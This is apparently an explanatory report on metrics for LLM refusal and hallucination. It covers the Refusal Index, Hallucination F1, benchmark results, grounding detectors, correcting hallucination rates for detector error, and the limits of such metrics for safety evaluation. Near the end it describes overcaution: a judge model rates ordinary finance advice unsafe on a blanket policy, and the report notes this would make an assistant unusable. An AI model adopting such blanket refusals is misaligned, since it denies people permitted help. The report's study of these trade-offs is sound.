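Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose the Refusal Index, a single number intended not to depend on how cautious a model is. It is the Spearman correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing and its probability of being wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to how likely it is to be wrong.

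A single response doesn't reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues question the model in two passes. The model may refuse questions in the first pass but must answer those same questions in the second. This sorts the questions into four groups, by whether the model refused and whether its answer was wrong. They then assume that the two hidden tendencies follow a joint bell-shaped distribution (a Gaussian copula) and find the correlation that best fits the four counts.

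If System B is System A with refusals switched off, the office already has the results of both passes. System A refused 340 questions, and 220 of the forced answers to them were hallucinated. It answered 660 questions without being forced, and 60 of those answers were hallucinated. The fitted index is about 0.80, so System A mostly refuses questions that it would otherwise answer with hallucinations.

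The study covered 16 models and five datasets. To test stability, Pan and colleagues used four prompts that made models more or less willing to refuse SimpleQA questions. From the least to the most cautious runs, the F-score fell by 0.50 on average and the index rose by 0.08, both as normalised differences. Rises and falls can cancel in such an average, and for the four models listed individually, the index changed by 0.06 to 0.19, rising for some and falling for others. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) avoids this cancellation, and it averaged 0.21 for the F-score and 0.08 for the index.

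The fall in F-score fits the guessing rule. The F-score was low, and the models were refusing questions that they would have answered correctly at a rate higher than half of it.

The index ranks models less consistently than the F-score. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. Across eight test settings, W was 0.90 for the F-score and 0.47 for the index. Pan and colleagues argue that the F-score's rankings agree mainly because they follow accuracy and refusal rates. Once they removed the influence of both, W was 0.39 for the F-score and 0.49 for the index. This supports their claim that the index measures something separate, but its lead over the F-score is small.

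The index also does not measure how often a model refuses. A model that refuses only its two or three worst questions could have a high index and still give hundreds of false answers. An office would need to see both the index and the error rate.

### "Hallucination F1"

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, a preprint from February 2026, define another F1, in which the positive class is "questions the model knows". An answer is a prediction that the model knows, and a refusal is a prediction that it doesn't. A correct answer is a true positive and a wrong answer a false positive. Refusing a question the model does know is a false negative. Then:

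precision = correct answers / all answers

recall = correct answers / (correct answers + unnecessary refusals)

Unlike SimpleQA's F-score, this metric does not penalise a model for refusing questions it could not answer correctly. Recall cannot be observed directly, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Altinisik and colleagues therefore compare two versions of one model. If the original answered a question correctly and the retrained version refuses it, they count the refusal as unnecessary.

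That estimate counts the original model's lucky guesses as knowledge. It also works only for comparing versions of the same model. A model that knew ten facts, answered those ten questions and refused everything else would have a Hallucination F1 of 1.

A guess still raises the score if its chance of being correct is more than half the current score, because answering a refused question always adds 1 to the denominator and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is correct. Scores on this metric are usually higher than F-scores for the same responses, so the threshold is usually higher too, but it can't go above 50%.

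The researchers used the metric to test VeriFY, their method for training a model to check its first answer and refuse to answer if a second attempt doesn't match. The table compares VeriFY with two other methods on trivia questions, using a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Correct | Incorrect | Unnecessary refusals | Precision | Recall | Hallucination F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
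| Refusing when repeated answers disagree | 14.8 | 1.7 | 40.6 | 89.6 | 26.8 | 41.2 |
| Training to refuse what it got wrong before | 33.5 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 85.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| VeriFY | 50.0 | 13.7 | 8.3 | 78.5 | 85.7 | 82.0 |

VeriFY has the highest F1 but also gives the most false answers. If each false answer carries a fixed penalty L, VeriFY scores highest only when L is below about 2.1. The second method scores highest from there to about 4.7, and the most cautious method does above that. Altinisik and colleagues call the other two methods overly conservative, which is fair for a trivia game but less clearly so for advice about benefits.

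### Recent results

SimpleQA Verified is Google's cleaned-up, 1,000-question version of SimpleQA. Google scores it with the F-score, but many reports give accuracy alone. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Models differ greatly in how readily they refuse, so their accuracy can't be compared fairly. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which covers the organisation's own runs of the test, lists refusal rates of 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that, on a related Google test, GPT-5 was right on 55.7% of all questions but 64.3% of those it attempted.

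In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that a wrong answer carries no penalty and that they should give their best guess. It discarded the scores it had measured without this instruction. Among the models it retested, refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. The instruction is in effect an open rubric with L = 0. It makes accuracy a fairer measure of what models know, but the scores no longer measure whether a model refuses when it should.

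*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It subtracts errors from correct answers, so L is 1, and scores run from −100 to 100. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above 0 when the test appeared in November 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13.

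Leading models now do much better. For the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports net scores of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", the share of errors among all responses that were not correct, at 4%. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

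The published figures are enough to work out F-scores for the two leaders:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect | about 5% | about 22% |
| Refused or partly answered | about 37% | about 10% |
| Net score (L = 1) | 54 | 46 |
| F-score | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more than four times as many false answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, and the F-score does not distinguish them.

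### What transfers to systems with documents

The guessing thresholds follow from arithmetic, so they hold for a domain-restricted system once "grounded" replaces "correct", but the model rankings may not. On SimpleQA, a model should answer if it is likely to recall the fact. But if the benefits office's handbook omits the 30-day rule, an assistant with 95% confidence in the deadline still has no chance of giving a grounded answer, so it should refuse under F1 and under any penalty above 0. A model that does very well on SimpleQA by answering from memory could easily fail here by doing the same.

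Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, so every refusal counts as a missed chance to answer correctly. Evaluators who test whether answers are grounded in documents also need a score that credits correct refusals, such as the grounded-refusal score.

Pan and colleagues measured the Refusal Index for five models. It averaged 0.48 on questions answered from memory, 0.32 when the models received a passage without the answer, and 0.24 when the passage contradicted itself. The figures are approximate because the researchers had to mix these questions with ordinary ones to calculate the index. They still suggest that a model can be reasonably good at recognising gaps in its memory and worse at recognising gaps in a document.

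Some tests that supply documents penalise unsupported statements. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal test from the company Harvey that checks each piece of work against the source documents. Work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This removes the reward for padding a memo with invented cases, but a hallucinated memo scores no worse than a missing one, so attempting work it can't support doesn't lower a model's score.

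The benefits office could write its own penalty into the assistant's instructions, for example stating that one unsupported answer cancels out three good ones. Kalai and colleagues tested such instructions only on questions without documents. The office would therefore need to try several penalties on its own questions and count the hallucinated answers and needless refusals for each one.

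## Automatic detectors of unsupported answers and the errors in their scores

Trying several penalties on 1,000 questions would leave the benefits office with thousands of answers to read. A detector could label them much faster, but it makes mistakes, so its count of hallucinated answers will differ from the true number. To judge the size of that difference, the office needs to know how the detector works and how its developers tested it.

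### How detectors decide

An entailment model, trained on pairs of sentences that people have labelled, estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the handbook's rule that a claimant must file an appeal within 30 days implies "The deadline is 30 days", contradicts "The deadline is 60 days", and neither implies nor contradicts "Payments continue during the appeal". A detector built on such a model flags an answer if the passages do not imply every part of it.

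Passages are usually much longer than the sentences in the training pairs, so *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) splits the text into windows of 320 tokens (words or parts of words) and runs two entailment models on each window. It takes the highest and average probabilities, adds simple measures such as word overlap, and passes everything to a small classifier trained on labelled answers. The windows don't overlap, so the detector can miss a contradiction that runs across a boundary.

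Another approach is to ask a general language model whether the passages support the answer. This needs no training data. In a variant called SelfCheckGPT, a model answers the same question several more times, and the detector flags an answer that the other attempts don't support. This method works only if the model's made-up claims vary from one attempt to the next.

Developers can also train a language model for the task. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-13B on about 15,000 responses in which people had marked the unsupported words. Such a detector learns the labellers' idea of what counts as unsupported, including their oversights.

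### One answer checked claim by claim

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, use a language model as the judge but give it one claim at a time. Their example is a company's policy on free trials, which has four sentences:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
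4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

A customer asks about the rules, and the assistant's answer contains five claims. The judge compares each claim with sentences 1 and 2, then with 2 and 3, then with 3 and 4, and finally with the whole policy.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
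| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Not found | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension | Not found | Not found | Not found | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The last comparison changes the result for the extension, because the evidence is in sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no pair contains all three. The detector flags an answer if any claim is contradicted or not found, so it flags this one, which has three such claims.

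In the experiments, the windows were 25 sentences long and overlapped by 10. Adding the final comparison raised recall from 0.66 to 0.72 on a test of 408 answers, with almost no loss of precision, but left F1 unchanged on a larger test. Splitting the answer into claims also helped only moderately. On the 408 answers, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.73 when it judged each whole answer with a single prompt and 0.78 when it used the full procedure.

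### DelucionQA and RAGTruth

In the detector scores that follow, "hallucinated" is the positive class unless stated otherwise.

*DELUCIONQA* (Sadat, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tests a system restricted to one domain. ChatGPT answered 913 questions about a Jeep, using text retrieved from the car's manual by four methods. Three crowd workers labelled each sentence of 2,038 answers, and each sentence received the majority label. In 738 answers (36%), the retrieved text did not support at least one sentence.

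Their best detector measured how much of each answer sentence overlapped with the retrieved text. On the 671 test answers, its F1 was 0.64 with "hallucinated" as the positive class and 0.78 with "not hallucinated". Flagging every answer as hallucinated would have scored 0.55 on the first measure, and flagging none would have scored 0.77 on the second. The detector was therefore modestly better than giving every answer the same label, which readers could not tell from the 0.78 alone.

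RAGTruth is much larger, with 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 prompts. The models answered questions, summarised news articles and described businesses. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field labelled each response, and a third reviewed those they differed on considerably. They found hallucinations in 43.1% of all responses and 29.1% of the answers to questions. The table shows the results for questions in the test set, in per cent.

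| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo as judge | 18.8 | 84.4 | 30.8 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 35.0 | 58.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo as judge | 33.2 | 90.6 | 48.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 61.6 | 76.3 | 68.2 |

Niu and colleagues report an F1 of 45.6% for GPT-4-turbo, but its precision and recall give 48.6%. Later results on the same test questions imply that only about 18% of the answers are hallucinated, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 31%, and GPT-3.5-turbo did no better.

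An imperfect detector can still help reduce hallucinations. For each of 450 prompts, Niu and colleagues used the trained Llama to choose between responses from two weak models. Choosing at random gave a hallucination rate of 52.4%, and choosing the response with fewer flagged passages gave 41.1%. When they accepted only responses with no flagged passages, the rate fell to 19.3%, but 122 prompts got no response.

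A detector's overall score on RAGTruth can also reflect how well it recognises the type of task. In that dataset, 68.6% of the business descriptions contain a hallucination. A program that flagged every business description and nothing else would have an F1 of 0.61 on the whole collection. GPT-4-turbo's F1 across all three tasks in the test set was 0.63. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns of this kind of correlation between data features and labels, which a trained detector could learn instead of the intended task.

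### Hallucinations written to order

HALT-RAG has a precision of 0.984, a recall of 0.974 and an F1 of 0.979 on the question-answering part of the HaluEval benchmark. Half of the answers in this benchmark are labelled as hallucinated because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote them under instructions to answer incorrectly. Those labels are wrong wherever the model answered correctly anyway.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared this test with the question-answering part of RAGTruth and with their own dataset, TRIVIA+. Models had given the answers in both datasets in the ordinary way. TRIVIA+ contains answers from three models to questions on general knowledge, medicine and other subjects, and trained annotators gave each sentence of an answer up to six labels. The table shows F1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge and for Mistral-7B, which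 Chen and colleagues trained separately for each test.

| Test | Hallucinated | Flagging everything | Claude as judge | Trained Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.67 | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth questions | about 18% | 0.31 | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.52 | 0.694 | 0.663 |

Mistral's F1 drops from 0.996 to 0.671 partly because hallucinations are less common in RAGTruth. Its published scores there imply a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of about 0.91, which would give an F1 of 0.78 if half of the answers were hallucinated. About two thirds of the drop remains after this adjustment for prevalence, probably because natural hallucinations are harder to recognise. HALT-RAG's developers tested it only on HaluEval, so its F1 of 0.979 is weak evidence of how well it would perform in a benefits office.

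The length of the passages also matters. On TRIVIA+, Claude's F1 fell from 0.71 for source texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and the trained Mistral's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. (The share of 35% hallucinated is higher than a random sample would give, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference.)

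### Scores after relabelling

Some apparent false alarms in RAGTruth were real hallucinations that the annotators had missed. When reviewers relabelled 408 of the responses, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels of 2,675 test responses and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as before.

On the revised labels, their detector had a precision of 0.78, a recall of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.85. The best of the four competitors, a commercial detector from Vectara, had a precision of 0.89 but a recall of only 0.61. On the 408 responses, it made no false alarms but detected only 27% of the hallucinated ones.

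The comparison may favour RT4CHART because the people who built it also revised the labels, relying partly on a language model. Yu and colleagues used the model to find 1,546 responses where its labels differed from the original annotators'. Two of the researchers then decided the labels for those responses and left the rest unchanged.

The choice of judge also changed the errors considerably. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised recall on the larger set from 0.92 to 0.99 but lowered precision from 0.78 to 0.66, so false alarms rose from 22% to 34% of flags. Yu and colleagues nevertheless call the performance broadly stable.

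### New domains and newer models

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven sets of claims, and each claim comes with a document and a human label. *GauntletScore* (2026) explains that the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across the eleven sets. Balanced accuracy doesn't treat either class as the positive one, and the share of unsupported claims doesn't affect it.

An average score can hide large differences between domains. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives Qwen3-32B an average of 77.6%, with 90.0% on the REVEAL dataset, 85.9% on RAGTruth and 60.2% on ExpertQA. Guessing would score 50%. A benefits office that knew only the average couldn't tell whether to expect a score near 90% or near 60% on its own handbook.

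Two detectors with the same balanced accuracy can also make different errors, as *GauntletScore* points out. The benefits office's detector, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, misses 12 of System A's hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 30 grounded ones. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 would miss 3 and wrongly flag 120.

*FaithBench* (2024) tested detectors on summaries from ten models that were recent at the time, after people had marked the hallucinations. The detectors were right only about 50% of the time. The paper used articles whose summaries existing detectors disagreed about most, so this figure doesn't show how well the detectors work on newer models in general. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested a method called FaithJudge on the same summaries. It reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0%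 and a macro F1 of 82.1% when the method used OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and a balanced accuracy of 60.8% when it used an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Better models usually hallucinate less often, which by itself lowers a detector's F1. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth's question-answering part are hallucinated, compared with 4.4% of GPT-4's. The office's detector would have an F1 of 0.87 on Llama's answers and 0.55 on GPT-4's if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The remaining hallucinations may also be harder to spot. Niu and colleagues found that detectors caught evident hallucinations more often than subtle ones.

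### A recall with part of its denominator missing

All of these recall figures depend on someone having labelled every answer in the test. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked only what their detector had flagged. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines without seeing the text. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into claims and compared the claims with passages retrieved from the guidelines. The researchers ran each of four search settings three times.

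The detector refuted 606 claims, counting repeats, and the researchers checked every one by hand:

| What the check found | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the detector was wrong | 235 |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 |

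Masimov and colleagues count only the first group as true hallucinations, which gives a precision of 45 to 51%, depending on the search setting. For a system that must answer only from its documents, the last two groups are also unsupported claims. Counting them as correct flags would raise precision across all settings from 47% to 61%.

Merging repeats of the same claim left 59 hallucinations, all of which a practising internist confirmed. A single run found 36 to 41% of the 59 on average, and three runs with the same setting together found 71 to 80%.

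But nobody knows the total number of hallucinations. A false claim that no run flagged isn't among the 59 and can't lower recall. The four settings together have a recall of 100% because the list contains only what they found. The early TREC competitions had the same problem when assessors judged only the documents that some system had returned.

The missing hallucinations make these recalls too high, but the single-run figures may be too low because each run seems to have started with a newly written answer. If GPT-5.4 made a mistake in the first run but not in the second, the detector could not have found it in the second, yet that run was still scored as having missed it.

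To estimate how many errors the detector had missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found 5 wrong. The sample deliberately included 11 claims that a second model had disputed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 6.7%.

At that rate, the detector would have missed about 452 false claims among the 14,274 it accepted. It caught 284, so its recall would be roughly 39%, or between 23% and 75% given the interval for the missed claims. These figures are rough because they depend on one expert, who judged whether the claims were clinically correct rather than whether they matched the guideline.

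Checking the claims with a second model would have removed only about half of the false alarms. When Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the same claims, it also refuted 113 of the 235 that in fact agreed with the guideline. False alarms did more harm here than in a system that only withholds answers, because GPT-5.4 rewrote every claim the detector refuted. The rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that remained flagged in the final answers.

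### Correcting a hallucination rate for detector errors

Suppose the benefits office doesn't read System A's answers and simply reports the share its detector flags. As before, the detector has a sensitivity, s, of 0.80 and a specificity, c, of 0.95. If π is the true share of hallucinated answers, the share flagged is

q = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

For System A, 48 correct flags and 30 false alarms make 78 flags out of 660 answers. The office would report a hallucination rate of 11.8%, although the true rate is 9.1%. The size and direction of the error depend on the true rate:

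| True hallucination rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% |
| 9.1% | 11.8% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 28% | 26% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

When the true hallucination rate is low, false alarms outnumber missed hallucinations, so the reported rate is too high. Above 20%, misses outnumber false alarms and the reported rate is too low. If the office cut System A's true rate from 9.1% to 2%, the reported rate would fall only from 11.8% to 6.5%, so a more than fourfold reduction would appear to be less than twofold.

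The office can solve the formula for π:

π = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For System A it gives (0.118 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.068/0.75, or 9.1%.

The correction fails if s + c equals 1, because the detector then flags hallucinated and grounded answers at the same rate, and the denominator is 0. If the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in q, s or c produce large errors in π. The result can also be negative. If the detector flagged only 3% of the answers, below the 5% false-alarm rate expected for grounded answers, the formula would give −2.7%. The office could report 0, but it should also suspect that the specificity is wrong.

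A more common problem is that s and c were measured on a different set of answers. If the specificity on System A's answers were really 0.92, the detector would flag 14.5% of them, and correcting with 0.95 would give 12.7% instead of 9.1%. If instead the sensitivity were really 0.60, the corrected rate would be 6.7%. Detectors' scores vary so much between domains that figures from a published benchmark are a poor basis for this correction.

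The office can avoid borrowing them by having people check random samples of both the flagged and the passed answers. The true rate is then

share flagged × share of flagged answers that are hallucinated + share passed × share of passed answers that are hallucinated.

For System A this is 0.118 × 0.615 + 0.882 × 0.021, which again gives 9.1%. The second sample has to be fairly large, because only about one passed answer in 50 is hallucinated. Masimov and colleagues' review of accepted claims was a check of this second kind, and its interval was wide because it covered only 100 claims.

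A detector can rank two systems without correction if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. The measured gap between them is then the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1, here 0.75, so the order stays the same. Sensitivity and specificity may differ if one system writes short answers and the other long ones, or if the detector is more likely to mark text as supported when its own model wrote it.

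### How many answers a test needs

The detector's sensitivity of 0.80 comes from 48 correct flags among 60 hallucinated answers. Another 60 hallucinated answers from the same assistant would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion p measured on n cases, shows how different:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% interval (z = 1.96) for sensitivity is about 0.68 to 0.88. For precision, where 48 of 78 flags were correct, the interval is 0.50 to 0.72.

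The formula applies to F1 only indirectly, through F∗, because F1 isn't a share of any group of answers. For this detector, F∗ is 48/90, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.63. Since F1 equals 2F∗ / (1 + F∗), the detector's F1 of 0.70 has an interval of about 0.60 to 0.78. Another detector with an F1 of 0.75 on a different sample of this size might not be any better.

Halving the interval takes about four times as many cases. To measure sensitivity to within five percentage points, the office would need about 240 hallucinated answers. At System A's hallucination rate, it would have to grade about 2,640 answers to find that many.

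In the cardiology study, the best search setting found 47 of the 59 hallucinations over three runs and the worst found 42. The intervals for recall, 0.68 to 0.88 and 0.59 to 0.81, overlap widely. Because all settings checked the same initial answers, a paired comparison could be more precise, but a difference of five hallucinations is still weak evidence for choosing one setting over another.

A corrected hallucination rate has three sources of sampling error. If N is the number of answers the detector labelled, and the developers measured sensitivity on n₁ hallucinated answers and specificity on n₀ grounded ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

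(q(1 − q)/N + π²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − π)²c(1 − c)/n₀) / (s + c − 1)².

With N = 660 and n₁ = n₀ = 500, System A's corrected rate of 9.1% has a 95% interval of about 5 to 13%. If people had labelled all 660 answers without error, the interval would have been about 7 to 12%. When hallucinations are rare, n₀ matters much more than n₁, because small errors in specificity affect many grounded answers.

These formulas assume that the answers are independent. DelucionQA has several answers to many of its questions, and RAGTruth has six to each prompt. If one badly written passage causes errors in all six models' answers, those errors provide less information than six independent ones, so the true intervals are wider than the formulas give.

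### Disagreement between labellers

A detector's F1 also depends on the people who supplied the labels. If two people disagree on a share d of the answers, and each marks a share π as hallucinated on average, the F1 of one person's labels against the other's is

F1 = 1 − d / 2π.

RAGTruth's annotators agreed on 91.8% of the responses, so the disagreement rate d is 0.082. With 43.1% of the responses hallucinated, one annotator's labels would have an F1 of about 0.90 when scored against the other's. If the annotators disagreed equally often on the test questions, where about 18% of the answers are hallucinated, that F1 would be 0.77.

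Labelling errors would lower even a perfect detector's score. Suppose a labeller catches 54 of System A's 60 hallucinated answers and wrongly marks 18 of the 600 grounded ones as hallucinated. A detector that identified exactly the right 60 would agree with the labeller on 54 of them, but would appear to raise 6 false alarms and miss 18 hallucinations. Its F1 would be 108/132, or 0.82.

A detector can score higher than the rate at which two people agree, because several people together can be more accurate than one. Chen and colleagues found that their annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed. A trained detector can also learn the labellers' habits and match their mistakes.

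Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. RAGTruth's annotators agreed on more than nine responses in ten, yet the reviewers of the 408 responses marked ten times as many passages as the annotators had. By contrast, DelucionQA's crowd workers had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.55, but their majority labels for unsupported sentences had an F1 of 0.92 against an expert's labels on 30 answers.

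Readers sometimes disagree because of the definition rather than carelessness. If the handbook requires an appeal "in writing" and the assistant tells a claimant to "send a letter", one reader may accept the answer and another may object that an email would also count. *FaithBench* has separate labels, "questionable" and "benign", for such cases. Niu and colleagues label possibly true additions as hallucinated but also tag them so other researchers can treat them differently.

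Counting questionable answers as hallucinated rather than grounded can change F1 noticeably. Suppose 20 of System A's 600 grounded answers are questionable and the detector flags 10 of them. The detector's F1 is 0.70 if all 20 count as grounded and 0.73 if they count as hallucinated. An evaluator can report both figures if the labellers recorded the questionable answers separately.

Labels from a language model avoid disagreement between human annotators but still contain errors, and they can greatly inflate the score of a detector similar to that model. Chen and colleagues tested a language-model judge with a few worked examples in its prompt. Its F1 was 0.69 against the human labels on TRIVIA+ and 0.93 against labels from another language-model judge.

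## Why these metrics do not carry over to open-ended safety evaluation

The people who labelled answers for RAGTruth and DelucionQA could check each answer against a source text. Evaluators who look for harmful behaviour usually have no such text. They may hold long conversations with a chatbot to see whether it encourages self-harm, or give an agent (a language model that can run programs and send messages) a task on a test computer and watch for anything dangerous. These evaluations are open-ended because nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong.

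F1 is informative only if five things are roughly true:

1. The evaluator has a list of items to score, and it includes everything that should be found.
2. People agree on the right label for each item.
3. Errors cost about the same, or at least differ by the ratio that F1 assumes.
4. The test has about the same mix of items as real use.
5. Nobody chooses the inputs to defeat the system.

The benefits office's test of 1,000 questions comes fairly close to meeting the conditions these metrics assume, although labellers disagree about some answers and a wrong deadline does more harm than a wrong opening time. Open-ended safety evaluation falls much further short of every condition, and it also tests for a property other than groundedness.

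### Grounded answers that are unsafe

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant answers questions from medicine leaflets.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "Keep the tablets below 25 °C." The leaflet has this instruction. | The leaflet's dosage table, copied exactly for a person who has just written that she wants to die. |
| Hallucinated | "The tablets smell faintly of mint." No leaflet mentions a smell. | "You can drink alcohol with these." The leaflet warns against it. |

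The dosage table is grounded and correct, so it would count as a true positive in the benefits office's F1. It is dangerous because of the person's earlier message, which a grader who compares the reply with the leaflet does not check. The smell of mint is hallucinated but harmless.

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai blog post about chatbots for refugees, gives a similar example. Advice to contact one's home embassy looks harmless and would suit most travellers, but it could expose a political asylum seeker to arrest or deportation.

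Refusing is not always safe, since a person in crisis may need a helpline number. But operators differ on this. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), by a team that tests chatbots for Singapore's government, gives the example of a company that wants its refund chatbot to avoid conversations about self-harm because of liability. That company would count even a kind and sensible reply as an error, though another would count it as a success. The paper also notes that a maker of aerospace parts has good reason to fear hallucinated technical details, while the operator of a companion chatbot may tolerate occasional inventions but not hateful content.

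### No complete list of failures

Cleverdon could calculate recall because his students had screened all 1,400 documents. Calculating it in open-ended safety evaluation would require a list of every harmful thing a system might do.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classed 170 of them, or 81%, as testing only known risks, mostly with fixed prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already expected, and only two uncovered risks that nobody had foreseen. A recall of 1 on one of the 170 known-risk benchmarks would show that a filter catches every known failure in that benchmark, but it would not measure whether the filter catches failures outside it.

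Evaluators even have to choose which unit to count. Suppose the benefits office lets an agent process appeals. In one run the agent takes 400 actions, one of which sends a claimant's medical file to the wrong address. The failure rate is 100% if they count runs and 0.25% if they count actions.

Chatbots raise the same difficulty because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. For each request, they collected the single response a model gives when it always picks its most likely next word, as well as 10,000 randomly sampled responses. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, labelled the results. The table shows the percentage of requests that got at least one harmful response.

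| Model | Single response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie when each gives one response per request, but differ by ten points after 10,000 responses. An evaluator who counts requests therefore has to report how many responses the system gave to each one.

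The right-hand column probably overstates the danger. A grader that wrongly flags an average of one harmless response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless responses. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B could include many such false alarms, and there is evidence that this grader produces them.

### Graders that disagree about harm

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human check of the StrongREJECT grader. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, and people labelled 6,642 of the outputs that the grader had flagged as harmful. They judged only 1,437 of these (22%) to be harmful, so the grader's precision on this sample was 0.22. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The grader's recall is unknown because nobody labelled the outputs it had not flagged, which is the same gap as in the cardiology study.

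The researchers then tried four other graders on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. However, StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output in the sample, so the sample contained far more misleading cases than an ordinary one would. The result shows that a second grader is a poor check on the first one's flags, but graders may still be useful on ordinary conversations.

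The labels also depended on how people defined "harmful". They counted an output as harmful if it showed an intention to comply, even if its instructions would never work. An evaluator concerned with real damage might count only instructions that work.

Graders disagree most where harm is a matter of judgement. In Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six language models judged about 350 requests and GPT-4o mini's replies to them. For requests about regulated advice, such as finance, or automated decisions, the share that a judge considered safe ranged from 13% to 81%. For requests about violence, self-harm and crime, no judge considered more than about 7% safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice replies unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. That policy is coherent,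 but a benefits office that adopted it could no longer run its assistant.

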